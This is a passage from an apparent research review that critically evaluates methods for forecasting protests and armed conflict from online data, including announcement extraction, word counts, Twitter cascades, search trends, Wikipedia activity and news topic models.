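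The planned-protest model was also less accurate on details than a model that only repeated frequent patterns from the recent past. Ramakrishnan and colleagues scored every EMBERS component on date, place, group and cause, with a maximum of 4. The planned-protest model averaged 2.76, and the history-based model averaged 3.0. The history-based model had an advantage, since it issued alerts only for combinations that had occurred at least twice in three months. Still, somebody who needs to know which group will march, and why, may learn more from recent protests than from automated analysis of an announcement.

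### Forecasting unusually prominent protests

EMBERS treated each announcement as a possible event. Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, instead counted announcements to predict whether a country would have a "significant" protest within the next three days. His data came from the company Recorded Future, which scanned more than 300,000 web sources in seven languages and recorded both when somebody mentioned a protest and when the protest was supposed to happen.

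By 5 June 2013, people on Twitter were calling for a demonstration against Hezbollah in downtown Beirut at noon on 9 June. The protest took place that day, and one protester died in clashes with Hezbollah supporters. The tweets gave the time and place, but the possibility of a death had to be inferred from other reports of rising tension in Lebanon.

Kallus counted a protest as significant when mainstream news reports of protest over three days averaged at least 2.875 times the country's usual level, after an adjustment for the growing number of sources. About 6 per cent of three-day periods in the 18 countries he studied met this threshold. The forecasts used the previous ten days of coverage, the amount of violent language in it, the type of country, and the number of tweets and news items that mentioned protests due in the next three days.

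He fed these into a *random forest*, which here consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions learned from past cases, and the share of trees that vote for a protest serves as a risk score. He trained it on data from January 2011 to early March 2013 and tested it on the following four months:

| | Random forest | "Same as today" |
|---|---|---|
| Significant protests caught | 75.5% | 27.0% |
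| Quiet periods correctly identified | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| Average of the two | 72.4% | 60.4% |

The forest clearly found more of the protests than the simple rule that tomorrow will be like today, and its AUC was 0.78, but it also raised many more false alarms. If 6 per cent of the test periods had a significant protest, about 14 per cent of the forest's alerts would have been correct, against 22 per cent for the simple rule. A user who wanted few false alarms could have raised the forest's threshold, so the simple rule's higher percentage does not make it the better method.

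Kallus called tweets about future dates particularly indicative of protest. His comparison cannot show how much they added, because his random forest also used recent coverage, violent language and country type. He reported better results for cities, with an AUC of 0.91, but there he applied the same standard for a significant protest to every city. Cairo alone supplied 23 per cent of the positive training cases, so knowing that a city was Cairo was itself a good predictor of protest.

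His main example was Egypt. Opponents of President Mohamed Morsi had called protests for 30 June 2013, the anniversary of his taking office. From 6 June, the model consistently predicted significant protest for the days around 30 June. On 28 June, when smaller protests had just begun, it predicted that they would continue for weeks. The army gave Morsi an ultimatum on 1 July and removed him on 3 July.

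The model would have given more than three weeks' warning of the protests, but Kallus ran it later, on archived data. The date was already known, and John Kerry, then US secretary of state, had publicly asked Egyptians to demonstrate peacefully that weekend. The forecast that protests would continue was more informative, since no one had announced several weeks of unrest, but neither forecast was about a coup.

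### Newer ways of reading announcements

*Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction* (Shukla and Sanghvi, 2025) applied much the same method as EMBERS to Indian newspapers, using 26,219 articles from January to March 2017. The software started from "protest" and "demonstration" and identified words that appear in similar contexts, including Indian terms such as "bandh" (a shutdown) and "dharna" (a sit-in). It then sorted articles by topic, because "strike" also brought up military strikes.

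They then tried to separate the people behind a protest from others named in the same article, such as a prime minister who calls a meeting about it. The program looked for phrases such as "calls for", as in a party that calls for a shutdown, and took names and dates from nearby statements.

In a hand-labelled sample of 2,500 articles, the filter had a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 69.5 per cent. For picking out statements about those actually involved, precision and recall were 64.3 and 63 per cent. These figures measure how accurately the relevant text was identified. Shukla and Sanghvi did not compare the announced protests with later events, so their study offers no evidence on how often an announcement in the Indian press leads to a protest. Its data and methods also predate the large language models now in use.

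Those models can work without a phrase list. The closest current counterpart to the EMBERS extractor forecasts internet traffic, not protests. *Can LLMs Forecast Internet Traffic from Social Media?* (Langlet, Burocchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gives Reddit discussions to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and asks for every upcoming event that might affect traffic, with a headline, date and time. Smaller versions of the model then estimate the size of the audience and, on a scale of 0 to 10, the likelihood that the event will happen as described. The program combines three separate answers for each item and merges duplicate events. It predicted between 56 and 92 per cent of the traffic spikes that had social causes.

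The same design could work for marches, and could add the estimates of audience and likelihood that the EMBERS phrase list lacked. But the traffic results are weak evidence that a model could estimate turnout for a new protest group, which has neither the official schedule nor the known audience of a football match or game release.

Researchers have started to use language models on protest material. Weener and Chang (2026), in *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, used GPT-4o to extract dates, places and calls to action from 62,321 posts about Taiwan's Bluebird protests of 2024. The model also read the text in 21,572 images, which can include dates printed on posters that a program matching phrases in posts would miss. Weener and Chang studied which posts attracted attention and made no forecasts.

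Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti forecast roadblocks in Bolivia. They used a language model to sort headlines into classes, including "March or roadblock announcement". Their best forecasts used these classes only to weight each headline, so the results do not show how much the announcements contributed.

### Dates that the program could not read

Two of the worst EMBERS failures came from misread dates, one of them in Brazil. In early 2015 the team switched to HeidelTime, date software that supported more languages but not Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules. In March about a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, and EMBERS picked up the beginning of the wave of protests but missed the sudden rise. According to Muthiah and colleagues, the translated rules were not good enough and had reduced the recall of the planned-protest model, which depends almost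 entirely on finding dates. The team later corrected the fault.

On 1 December 2014, Mexicans angry about the 43 missing students protested in many cities. They had chosen the second anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto's inauguration, and on Twitter they wrote the date as "#1Dmx", for 1 December, Mexico. EMBERS forecast a nationwide event for that day but missed the individual cities and the size of the protests. The team thought one of the main reasons might be that its software could not recognise the hashtag as a date.

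People had published the date, and a Mexican student could have read it easily, so the two failures had little to do with the unpredictability of crowds. The Brazilian fault is especially troublesome for anyone relying on such a system, because a system that fails to read dates issues no warnings, just as it would in a quiet month.

A current language model would probably interpret "#1Dmx" correctly, but people can also disguise an announcement. The name of Taiwan's Bluebird protests, Qing Niao, looks and sounds like Qing Dao, the place where people gathered, so a program would need to recognize the pun to identify the location. Weener and Chang explain that activists used the pun because Meta, which owns Threads, had said it would show users less political content.

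### What an alert adds to an announcement

A program that forecasts a march for Friday after a union has announced one adds little new information. Its main contribution is to process thousands of sources in several languages, which no embassy or newsroom could do by hand. That coverage is worth paying for, particularly when it includes protests in small towns or by minor groups. The program mostly collects announcements and offers little insight into the causes of unrest.

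Forecasters can add to an announcement by estimating turnout, which the organisers do not know in advance. Organisers may hope for 100,000 people and get a few hundred. Muthiah and colleagues considered retweets a direct sign of a planned event's popularity and thought news mentions gave no indication of it. But they scored alerts on date and place, so their results do not show whether retweets predict turnout.

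Violence is even harder to predict, because organisers rarely announce it and may not want it. EMBERS predicted a violent protest in Caracas for 18 February 2014. The summary attached to the alert drew on an article from the day before, which reported that opposition supporters would march to the interior ministry on the 18th. The summary also mentioned that three people had died in protests on 12 February, which was a much better reason to expect violence than anything in the call to march. The alert identified the participants as business people, although the summary listed students and an opposition leader among the major players.

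*Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (Alvisi and Tesconi, 2026) traced calls to demonstrate in Italy on 17 October 2026 against low wages and rising living costs, under the name Italia in Piazza. The group's Instagram page opened on 4 October. Its WhatsApp community soon reached the membership limit, and on 7 October a single account created a national Telegram chat and 15 regional ones within 40 minutes. Thousands marched on the 17th, and clashes and looting followed in Milan, Turin and Bologna.

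Anyone who followed these channels could have forecast the marches, but the looting was harder to predict. According to press reports, those involved in the clashes did not belong to the established radical groups, so a forecaster could not have relied on the usual organisers' past behaviour. Alvisi and Tesconi later used a language model to look for messages promoting violence or hate in two chats that emerged from the movement. The model labelled 1.7 per cent of messages this way in the chat of a splinter group, Movimento 17 Ottobre, and 0.14 per cent in the more moderate chat. Such a difference might help forecasters judge which group's next march is more dangerous, but both chats began after the first riots, and nobody had checked the model's labels against human judgement.

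Movimento 17 Ottobre called new protests for Saturday 24 October. On 22 October, Il Tempo's *Verso un sabato da paura* (2026) reported that gatherings were planned for three in the afternoon in more than 20 cities, up from an initial eight, and named some of the squares. Il Giornale's *Le piazze iniziali non sono più valide* (2026) reported that the organisers cancelled the announced meeting places on 23 October. They also posted their last Telegram message that day, having already urged members to move to Signal, where outsiders can see much less. Demonstrations still took place on the 24th. The police had good reason to prepare for that Saturday, but an alert naming a square could have sent them to the wrong part of the city.

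## Changes in online activity: keywords, searches and cascades

Organisers sometimes hide the date of a protest, and spontaneous protests have no date to announce. Forecasters have therefore also looked for changes in how often large numbers of people use certain words online, how posts spread between them, what they search for, and which Wikipedia pages they read or edit. A rise in any of these activities might mean that more people are thinking of protesting, or that they are reading about a recent protest. Much of the difficulty is in distinguishing between these two explanations.

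### Counting protest words

In *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting*, Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues describe the part of EMBERS that counted words. Experts on Latin America compiled a dictionary of 962 terms, including "protesta", "salir a la calle" (take to the streets) and the names of politicians. The team collected about 500 million tweets from six countries between November 2012 and August 2014, plus articles from 6,236 news sites and posts from 3,262 blog sites. They kept only items with at least three different dictionary terms, and counted each term's daily appearances separately for Twitter, news and blogs.

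To these counts they added the exchange rate against the dollar, the number of requests to Tor (a tool that hides a user's identity and location), and figures from ICEWS and GDELT, a similar database of events in the news. This made 2,988 measurements a day. The model used them to estimate the probability $p_{t+1}$ of a nationwide protest by the general population on the following day:

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j x_{j,t}$$

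Here $x_{j,t}$ is measurement $j$ on day $t$, and $\beta_j$ is its weight. The team had only 669 days of data, so an ordinary regression could have found weights that fitted the past perfectly by chance. They used *LASSO*, which adds a penalty for large weights. In its logistic form, it looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_t\Bigl[y_{t+1}\log p_{t+1}+(1-y_{t+1})\log(1-p_{t+1})\Bigr]+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

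where $y_{t+1}$ is 1 if a protest took place and 0 if not. The first part is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second part grows with the weights, so a word that barely improves the fit is not worth its penalty and gets a weight of exactly zero. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer words in the model. The team chose $\lambda$ by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the training days and checking the model on them.

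They trained the model on 300 days, tested it on the next 10, 20 or 30, then moved everything forward by five days and repeated the process. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and are high only if both are high. The scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, which sounds impressive. But nationwide protests were so common in these countries that somebody who issued an alert every single day would have done nearly as well. The last column below estimates that person's score from the average number of protest days in the 30-day tests:

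| Country | Days with a protest | Model's F1 | F1 for an alert every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 43% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 79% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Colombia | 47% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Mexico | 74% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Paraguay | 57% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Venezuela | 70% | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The model's scores are also somewhat too high because the team picked the alert threshold that gave the best F1 on the test days themselves, which a real forecaster could not do before knowing the outcomes. A threshold near zero would have produced an alert every day, so this procedure could hardly give an F1 much below the last column. The online data probably helped in Argentina and Brazil, but there is little sign that they did in Paraguay or Venezuela.

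Korkmaz and colleagues compared their model with a different baseline, which predicted a protest whenever there had been one the day before. The model had better or steadier scores in five of the six countries. They also valued it because an analyst can see which inputs it selected. For Brazil it selected "racismo", a word that became more frequent in the news a few days before a protest against racism in the capital in January 2014. For Venezuela it selected Tor use and the word "represión", which people tweeted more often before and during the student protests of February 2014.

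These choices make sense, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation for a word's selection afterwards. With so many candidates and only 300 training days, some will match the protests by chance. The model also selected Brazil's exchange rate, which began to rise just as the June 2013 protests started, and a single coincidence like this may be enough for the model to select a measurement. The advantage of combining sources is more convincing. Around May 2014, a peak in Venezuelan protests showed up clearly in blogs but not at all in the Twitter counts.

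### Letting the vocabulary grow

A fixed dictionary misses grievances that its compilers did not foresee. Another part of EMBERS, *dynamic query expansion*, built a new vocabulary from current tweets. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. The program collected tweets that contained a few starting words, such as "protest" and "march".
2. It ranked the other words in those tweets, giving the most weight to words that were common in them but rare elsewhere.
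3. It used the top-ranked words to collect more tweets, and ranked the words again.
4. It stopped when the list and the weights no longer changed, usually after three to five rounds.

Suppose people in a town are angry about a shortage of cooking gas. The first round might turn up "gas" and the name of the supplier, and the next might find tweets that mention both but never use the word "protest". The program grouped the resulting tweets, partly by looking for places with an unusual number of them. A classifier then decided whether each group justified an alert.

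Query expansion averaged 2.97 over one month on the EMBERS team's four-point quality score, slightly above the word-count model (2.88) and slightly below the history-based model (3.0). It beat the history-based model in Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, where many people used Twitter, but did much worse in Chile (1.88 against 2.87).

The averages leave out alerts that matched no event, so they do not show how many false alarms query expansion caused. Some are likely, because ambiguous words can cause errors. For example, the Spanish "marcha" means a march, but "en marcha" means "under way".

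### Following a topic from user to user

Word counts don't show who is talking to whom. A thousand people who complain about bus fares separately produce the same count as a thousand who take up the subject from one another, though the second group may be closer to acting together. In *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this difference with 353 million tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela. They kept only those with at least three protest-related terms.

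An *activity cascade* starts with one tweet, say from Ana. If Bruno follows her and posts his own protest-related tweet within a fixed time, such as four hours, his tweet joins the cascade. Carla, who follows Bruno but not Ana, can then join by posting one within four hours of Bruno's. The cascade ends when no follower posts in time.

Bruno does not have to reply to Ana or even mention her subject, so they may simply have watched the same news. The team also built cascades from mentions and retweets, which are better evidence that one user influenced another.

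Large cascades are rare, and the team used a mathematical model borrowed from research on epidemics to explain why. Let $\alpha_{\max}$ be the highest rate at which any user posts, and $1/\delta$ the average time for which a tweet can draw in followers. Let $\rho(A)$ be the spectral radius of the network, a number that tends to be higher when users have more connections. If $\alpha_{\max}\rho(A)<\delta$, the expected duration $T$ of a cascade among $n$ users is limited:

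$$E[T]\le\frac{\log n+1}{\delta-\alpha_{\max}\,\rho(A)}$$

Since $\log n$ grows very slowly, a cascade will be short even in a huge network as long as people post infrequently. If they post more often, large cascades become possible. The proof assumes that connected users follow each other.

In simulations on ten networks of Mexican users, cascades suddenly became much larger once the posting rate passed a certain level, rather like the riot in Granovetter's model. Real cascades, however, shrank gradually when researchers removed users or tweets from them at random. A handful of influential people did not account for the cascades' size either. Even starting with the best-connected users, the researchers needed 80 per cent of the participants to get a cascade 80 per cent as large as the original.

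For the forecasts, the researchers calculated 114 properties of each day's cascades, such as their number, size, duration and growth. They dropped those that were closely correlated with others, which left 13, and used LASSO to choose among these. In Brazil, the probability of a protest the next day depended on how long the cascades lasted and how fast they grew.

The team tested the model on 21 days in November 2013. It was right on 20 of them in Mexico and on 76 per cent of them in Brazil and Venezuela. It did better than both the word-count model and a model based only on the previous day's events. However, three weeks is a very short test, and the team reported results for the threshold with the highest accuracy.

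They also trained the model on earlier months and tested it on the Brazilian protests of June 2013, where it was right on 83 per cent of days. But the event record contained protests by the general population on 29 of the 30 days, so an alert every day would have been right 97 per cent of the time. The model issued alerts for 25 of those 29 days and for the only day without a protest. The reported AUC of 0.86 depends entirely on how the model ranked that one day against the others.

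More encouragingly, the forecast probabilities peaked on the days when the protests became nationwide and violent. A score based on whether any protest took place does not reflect this, although a city government would probably care much more about the size of the protests than about whether any took place.

Cascades can sometimes signal a gathering before anyone has called for it. On 27 January 2013, a nightclub fire in the Brazilian city of Santa Maria killed more than 230 people. Tweets about the fire grew into a cascade, and 35,000 people marched the next day. Another cascade included a tweet calling for a protest on 7 September, which a program that reads announcements could also have found.

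### Settling on a hashtag

People who fear arrest will want to know how many others are going to a protest. If thousands of them use the same hashtag, they can see that they are not alone. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how far a country's Twitter users concentrate on a few hashtags:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times people used hashtag $i$, $n$ is the number of hashtags and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per hashtag. If people use four hashtags 25 times each, $G$ is 0. If they use one of them 97 times and the others once each, $G$ is 0.72.

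During the Arab Spring, days of high concentration tended to come before days with more protests. In nearly 14 million tweets from 16 countries between November 2010 and December 2011, a rise of one standard deviation in the coefficient was associated with about 25 per cent more protests the next day. This figure allows for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole region on the same day. It describes past data and does not come from a forecasting test.

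The pattern was also much less useful for anticipating the first protest than later ones. Egypt's first major protests took place on 25 January 2011, but the hashtag "#jan25" did not appear in the data until 19 January, when it made up 0.1 per cent of Egyptian tweets. In Bahrain, concentration jumped almost immediately after protests began on 14 February. Concentration could also rise for reasons unrelated to protest. In Qatar, it peaked on 2 December 2010, when the country learned that it would host the 2022 World Cup.

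### General talk and calls to protest

These Twitter methods all mix calls to protest with other talk about politics. A post saying "March on Saturday" and a complaint about last Saturday's march both add one to the count for "march". A rise in the count before a protest may mean that people are getting angrier, or just that organisers are advertising it.

The study of Egyptian tweets mentioned earlier found support only for posts about future protests, which is a reason to suspect that word counts work in large part because they pick up announcements. But the study covered one country during a revolution, when people presumably talked about politics all the time. In a calmer country, a sudden rise in political talk might be a stronger warning sign.

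Bastos, Charpentier and Mercea found that activity on Twitter and Facebook could forecast increases in participation for some protests but not for others, as reported in *Protest activity can be predicted by social media, study finds* (Grover, 2015).

Any warning may also be brief. In a later study, Bahrami and colleagues used tweets from November 2016 to forecast protests against Donald Trump's election. According to Timoneda and Wibbels's *Spikes and Variance* (2021), the study's forecasts for 15 and 16 November were perfect, but three days earlier the probabilities had been close to 50%. Protests were common across the United States on both dates, so the perfect forecasts were fairly easy to make.

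Most of this work relied on large samples of tweets, but the platform, now called X, has since restricted access to this data. The research on Threads and Telegram in the previous section tracked posts by organisers and their supporters, but did not test whether changes in activity could forecast a protest.

### Searches in Latin America

Search data have some advantages over posts. People search in private, so they may be more candid, and researchers can study totals without looking at anyone's account. Google Trends publishes figures for how often people in a place search for a given word. It takes a random sample of searches and calculates the word's share of them in each hour, day or week. The period with the highest share scores 100, and Google scales the others against it, so a week with half that share scores 50.

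In *Open source data reveals connection between online and on-street protest activity* (2016), Qi, Manrique and colleagues used these figures to forecast protests in Latin America a week ahead. They found that pairs of words worked better than single words, which often had other meanings. The most useful words were "protesta", "huelga" (strike), "manifestación" (demonstration), "marcha" and "paro" (usually a stoppage in Latin America, but more often unemployment in Spain).

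For each pair, they looked at the volume of searches and at its *momentum*, the change since the week before. If both rose more than one standard deviation above their usual level, the method predicted a protest in the following week. The detailed results for Mexico and Venezuela, which were among the worst, show two very different kinds of performance:

| Number of weeks | Mexico | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
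| Alert, then a protest | 3 | 27 |
| Alert, but no protest | 1 | 18 |
| Protest without an alert | 9 | 9 |
| No alert and no protest | 58 | 17 |

In Mexico, three-quarters of the method's alerts were correct, but it missed three-quarters of the weeks with protests. In Venezuela, it detected three-quarters of the weeks with protests, but only 60 per cent of its alerts were correct, and protests took place in 51 per cent of weeks anyway.

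Qi and colleagues rated performance by adding accuracy, recall and the share of quiet weeks that the method identified correctly, for a maximum of 3. The method scored 2.09 for Mexico and 1.86 for Venezuela, while tossing a coin each week would score about 1.5. The team pointed out that Venezuela's score was closer to 3 than to 0, but this only means that it was higher than a coin toss would score. Never predicting a protest in Mexico would score 1.83, because the measure counts quiet weeks twice and Mexico had a lot of them.

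They also reported that the overall score fell by nearly 35 per cent when they forecast two weeks ahead. A fall of that size would lower Mexico's score to about 1.36, below the score for a coin toss. On this evidence, searches can give about one week's notice at best.

The method did best in Chile, where many protests were about education and students did much of the protesting. Its score there was more than 15 standard deviations better than when the team shuffled the protest dates at random. That rules out pure luck, but the test is an easy one because shuffling breaks up waves of protest. A forecaster who simply predicted more protests after each one would probably have passed it too.

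The Mexican results also differ strikingly from those for word counts in how often protests occurred. Qi and colleagues recorded protests in only 12 of 71 weeks, while Korkmaz and colleagues recorded them on about three-quarters of days, even though both used the event record of the same IARPA programme. They evidently selected different events or periods, so their scores cannot be used to judge whether searches are better or worse than tweets.

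### Steady interest in Google Trends

Google's scaling causes problems for rare words. Some hour in every week must score 100, even if only a few people searched for "protest" in it. An hour's score also depends on which week the researcher downloads. For example, police in Baltimore arrested Freddie Gray in April 2015, and he died a week later. One hour on 17 April scored 100 in the week that ended on 21 April. In a week that included 24 April, the same hour hardly stood out, and the peak on 24 April was small compared with the one on 25 April, when the protests turned violent.

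Timoneda and Wibbels dealt with this by downloading every possible seven-day period within three months. Each hour then appeared in seven overlapping weeks, and they averaged its scores. Next, they calculated how much the scores varied within each half-day and divided this by the average, which gives the *coefficient of variation*:

$$CV=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\mu$ the mean. When few people are interested in protests, scores jump between zero and high values, and the coefficient is large. When interest is steady, scores vary less and the coefficient falls. In Baltimore the variation began to fall around 12 April, the day of the arrest and almost two weeks before the violence. If this was more than coincidence, searches gave some warning of an event that no organiser had announced.

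To test the idea more widely, Timoneda and Wibbels selected 130 protests in American metropolitan areas between 2017 and 2019. For comparison, they selected 133 cases in which a place had gone three months without a protest, and assigned each a false protest date at the end of the second month. They then trained a model to distinguish the two groups using the highest and lowest coefficients between one and seven weeks before the real or false date, and tested it on cases left out of the training data.

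The model had an AUC of 0.92 and an accuracy of 85 per cent. It identified 110 protests and missed 13, and it classified 114 quiet cases correctly and raised false alarms for 26. These counts imply 123 protests and 140 quiet cases, not 130 and 133. The protests ranged in size from one person to 60,000, and the data stopped a week before each of them, so this would be an excellent result if it held up in practice.

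The result probably would not hold fully in practice, because about half the cases were protests, a far higher share than a forecaster would normally face. If only one case in 20 were a protest, about 20 per cent of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

The choice of quiet cases matters even more. A place with no recorded protests in three months is likely to be small and politically inactive. It will also have few searches for "protest" in any week of the year, which makes its scores erratic and its coefficient high. Most of the protests in the sample had at least 1,000 participants and probably took place in larger cities. The model could therefore have performed well by distinguishing between types of city, even if it could not predict when people would protest.

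The sample also leaves out the hardest cases. Police in a city with frequent protests want to know whether next week will be different from this one, even though people are searching for "protest" in both weeks. Quiet cases had to come from cities that had gone three months without a protest, which excluded cities with frequent small protests. This rule also excluded cities where residents were searching for news of a march elsewhere, if they had held any protest of their own in that period.

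Another of their analyses partly answers this objection. It adjusted for fixed differences between metropolitan areas, and the two groups had about the same predicted probability of protest until roughly a month before the date. The probabilities then diverged, with significant differences two weeks and one week ahead, as would be expected if the searches contained information about timing. But this analysis used the full sample and wasn't tested on new cases, and the gap on the day was only 7 percentage points. A fairer test would compare weeks before protests with quiet weeks in the same cities.

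Timoneda and Wibbels also built a model that predicted the exact day of a protest from data for the previous two weeks. It caught 78 per cent of protests and on average raised no false alarms. This is hard to believe, particularly since a simpler model did no better than chance on the same data. They also report an average of 30 protests in each of ten rounds of testing, but dividing 130 protests into ten groups would put only 13 in each.

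The scaling could be part of the explanation. A peak in searches on the day of a protest lowers the scores of all the other hours in the same seven-day download. If a download ran past the date of the protest, the protest would affect the scores for the hours before it. A forecaster working in real time would have data only from weeks that had already ended. The main model largely avoids this problem because it left a gap of a week.

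A newer working paper, *Clicks to Chants* (2024), found that searches for "protest" rose with the number of protests in the United States and 23 English-speaking democracies. It compared searches with protests in the same week, so some of the searches may have come from people who had just seen a protest on the news. The finding therefore supports using searches to detect protests more than to forecast them.

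### Wikipedia edits and protests in autocracies

Most of the studies so far covered one or a few countries, where many protests were legal and well reported. *Listening to the Digital Pulse of Dissent* (Oswald, 2026) summarises two studies with much wider coverage. One uses changes to Wikipedia pages to forecast protests in 93 autocracies, month by month.

Oswald counted the edits to Wikipedia pages on 48 topics in each country, such as human rights, censorship, religion and the parliament. The idea is that when people argue about an issue, some also argue about how Wikipedia should describe it. In Iran, for example, edits on women's rights rose when activists went on hunger strike, received prison sentences or died. Most pages change very little. A country's page on its law had about two edits in an average month, but as many as 823 in the busiest month.

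The models consisted of decision trees, and Oswald tested them on years he had left out of the training data. He forecast protests against the government, which took place in 25 to 30 per cent of country-months, and rallies in its support, which took place in 5 to 7 per cent. Forecasting the rallies was a way to test the idea that edits reflect a dispute between two sides, since such edits should help to forecast the protests of both.

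Edits alone predicted both kinds fairly well. The best model often combined edits with past protests, though not in every test year or on every measure, and all the models performed worse on 2019 than on other years. In his earlier preprint on this research, *Listening to the wind of change*, Oswald also compared edits with more traditional indicators and found that edits improved the forecasts.

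This method's main advantage is its reach, since Wikipedia is open to everyone and covers countries with almost no independent newspapers. But a monthly forecast for a whole country does not show which week or city to watch. It is also unclear who makes the edits. Iranians abroad can edit a page about Iran, and they may be responding to news that a forecaster could have read directly.

### Page views, searches and the intensity of conflict

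Oswald's other study, on armed conflict, uses views of each country's Wikipedia page and Google searches for the country in seven languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese. These mostly measure interest from people outside the country. Interest in Ukraine rose before Russia took Crimea in 2014 and again before the full-scale invasion in 2022, when the military build-up was already in the news.

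The models forecast the number of violent incidents recorded by ACLED and three kinds of deaths recorded by UCDP: in battles, in fighting between non-state groups, and in attacks on civilians. Oswald made monthly forecasts for countries worldwide and for provinces in Africa. Forecasting was harder for provinces, because only 18 per cent of province-months had an incident, compared with 62 per cent of country-months in Africa.

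Views and searches did well alone, but did best when combined with data on past violence. Until fighting begins, models that rely on past violence tend to predict that a peaceful place will stay peaceful. In Nigeria in 2023, adding the online data made the forecasts less cautious, and the online data alone followed the general rises and falls in violence.

This recent work is some of the better evidence that online activity can improve forecasts over a strong baseline. But it concerns the intensity of violence, much of it in countries where people were already fighting. A model can improve such forecasts without being able to predict when a peaceful country will go to war.

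Oswald warns that interest in a country can rise for reasons unrelated to conflict, such as a football World Cup. The seven languages also leave out Arabic, Hindi and Urdu, whose Wikipedias are less active, so the method may miss what many people close to a conflict are reading.

An earlier model based on page views was tested more strictly, in a competition that included forecasts made before the outcomes were known. According to The Loop's *Using Wikipedia for conflict forecasting*, its results on past data were promising but mixed, and its predictive power for the real forecasts was up to 62 per cent higher. Page views were most useful for detecting early signs of rising tension and for following long-term trends, such as those in Egypt, Nigeria and Cameroon. They were less useful for predicting sudden, sharp changes in a conflict's intensity.

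## News text and language models in conflict forecasting

Page views show how many people are reading about a country, but not what they are reading. News articles partly fill that gap. They also go back decades, so forecasters can train a model on wars that began long before Twitter existed. But researchers can't put several million articles straight into a regression. They first have to reduce them to a few numbers for each country and month, without knowing beforehand which words will matter.

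### Turning articles into topics

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) collected more than four million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, *The Economist* and the news aggregators BBC Monitor and LatinNews. They assigned an article to a country if its title or opening paragraph named the country or its capital. They then ran a *topic model*, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles.

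Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about the economy, "price" and "worker" have high probabilities and "troop" has a very low one. The model treats each article as a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word $w$ at any given place in article $d$ is

$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{d,k}\,\phi_{k,w}$$

where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the article and $\phi_{k,w}$ is the probability of the word in that topic. The program looks for the shares and word lists that best fit the articles as they were written. An article about dockers striking for higher wages might come out as 60 per cent economy, 30 per cent politics and 10 per cent trade. The researchers read the word lists afterwards and give the topics names, which have no effect on the forecasts.

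Averaging the topic shares of all the articles about a country in a month gives the country's topic shares for that month. Mueller and Rauh used at most 30 topics. With many more, a topic might cover only one particular war, which would help little in predicting the next one.

Monthly shares jump about, especially in countries that the press seldom covers, so the forecasters also calculate a smoothed version that they call a *stock*. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, give the formula for topic $k$ in month $T$:

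$$X_{k,T}=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.8^{\,T-t}\,w_t\,x_{k,t}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}0.8^{\,T-t}\,w_t}$$

Here $x_{k,t}$ is the topic's share in month $t$ and $w_t$ is the amount of text about the country that month. Each month counts for 80 per cent as much as the one after it. Suppose military news has long made up 5 per cent of a country's coverage, then jumps to 15 per cent and stays there. The stock rises to 7 per cent in the first month and 8.6 per cent in the second. If the amount of news also doubles in the first month, the stock rises to 8.3 per cent that month instead of 7 per cent.

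Mueller and Rauh gave these numbers to a random forest, the method Kallus used for protests, along with three measures of past violence: the time since the last month with any deaths, with at least 50 deaths, and with at least 500. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, they re-estimated the topics and the forest using only data available at the time.

Some of the most useful topics have nothing to do with violence. In the month before an outbreak in a long-peaceful country, terrorism took up almost twice its usual share of the news, while the shares of economics, trade, transport and international relations fell. In one of the decision trees, the risk of an outbreak was 4.1 per cent where little of the recent coverage was about international relations and 1.9 per cent elsewhere. A dictionary of protest words, like the one in EMBERS, would miss a fall in ordinary business news.

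In *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, Walterskirchen (2026) compared topic models with five other ways to turn text into numbers, because methods that work in other fields may not work for conflict. The other five, tested on the same prediction task, were a dictionary of conflict terms, two dictionaries that score emotional tone, a method that places texts on a scale, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

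### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh count a conflict onset when a country has at least one death from organised violence after a month without any, a much looser threshold than UCDP's 25 deaths a year. Their data contained 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, a base rate of 3.8 per cent.

The risk varies widely around the average, depending on how long ago the violence stopped. Just after the killing stops, the risk that it will resume is close to 40 per cent a month. After two years it is about 0.5 per cent, and after ten years about 0.2 per cent. Almost 90 per cent of all onsets came within two years of the previous violence, because countries tend to fall back into conflict repeatedly, a pattern known as the *conflict trap*.

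Anyone can therefore forecast most outbreaks by pointing to places where people were fighting recently. Predicting violence in a country that has long been at peace is what Mueller and Rauh call the *hard problem*. They tested it on countries that had gone ten years without a death. These are the AUCs for forecasts one month ahead:

| Information used | All onsets | Onsets after ten peaceful years |
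|---|---|---|
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

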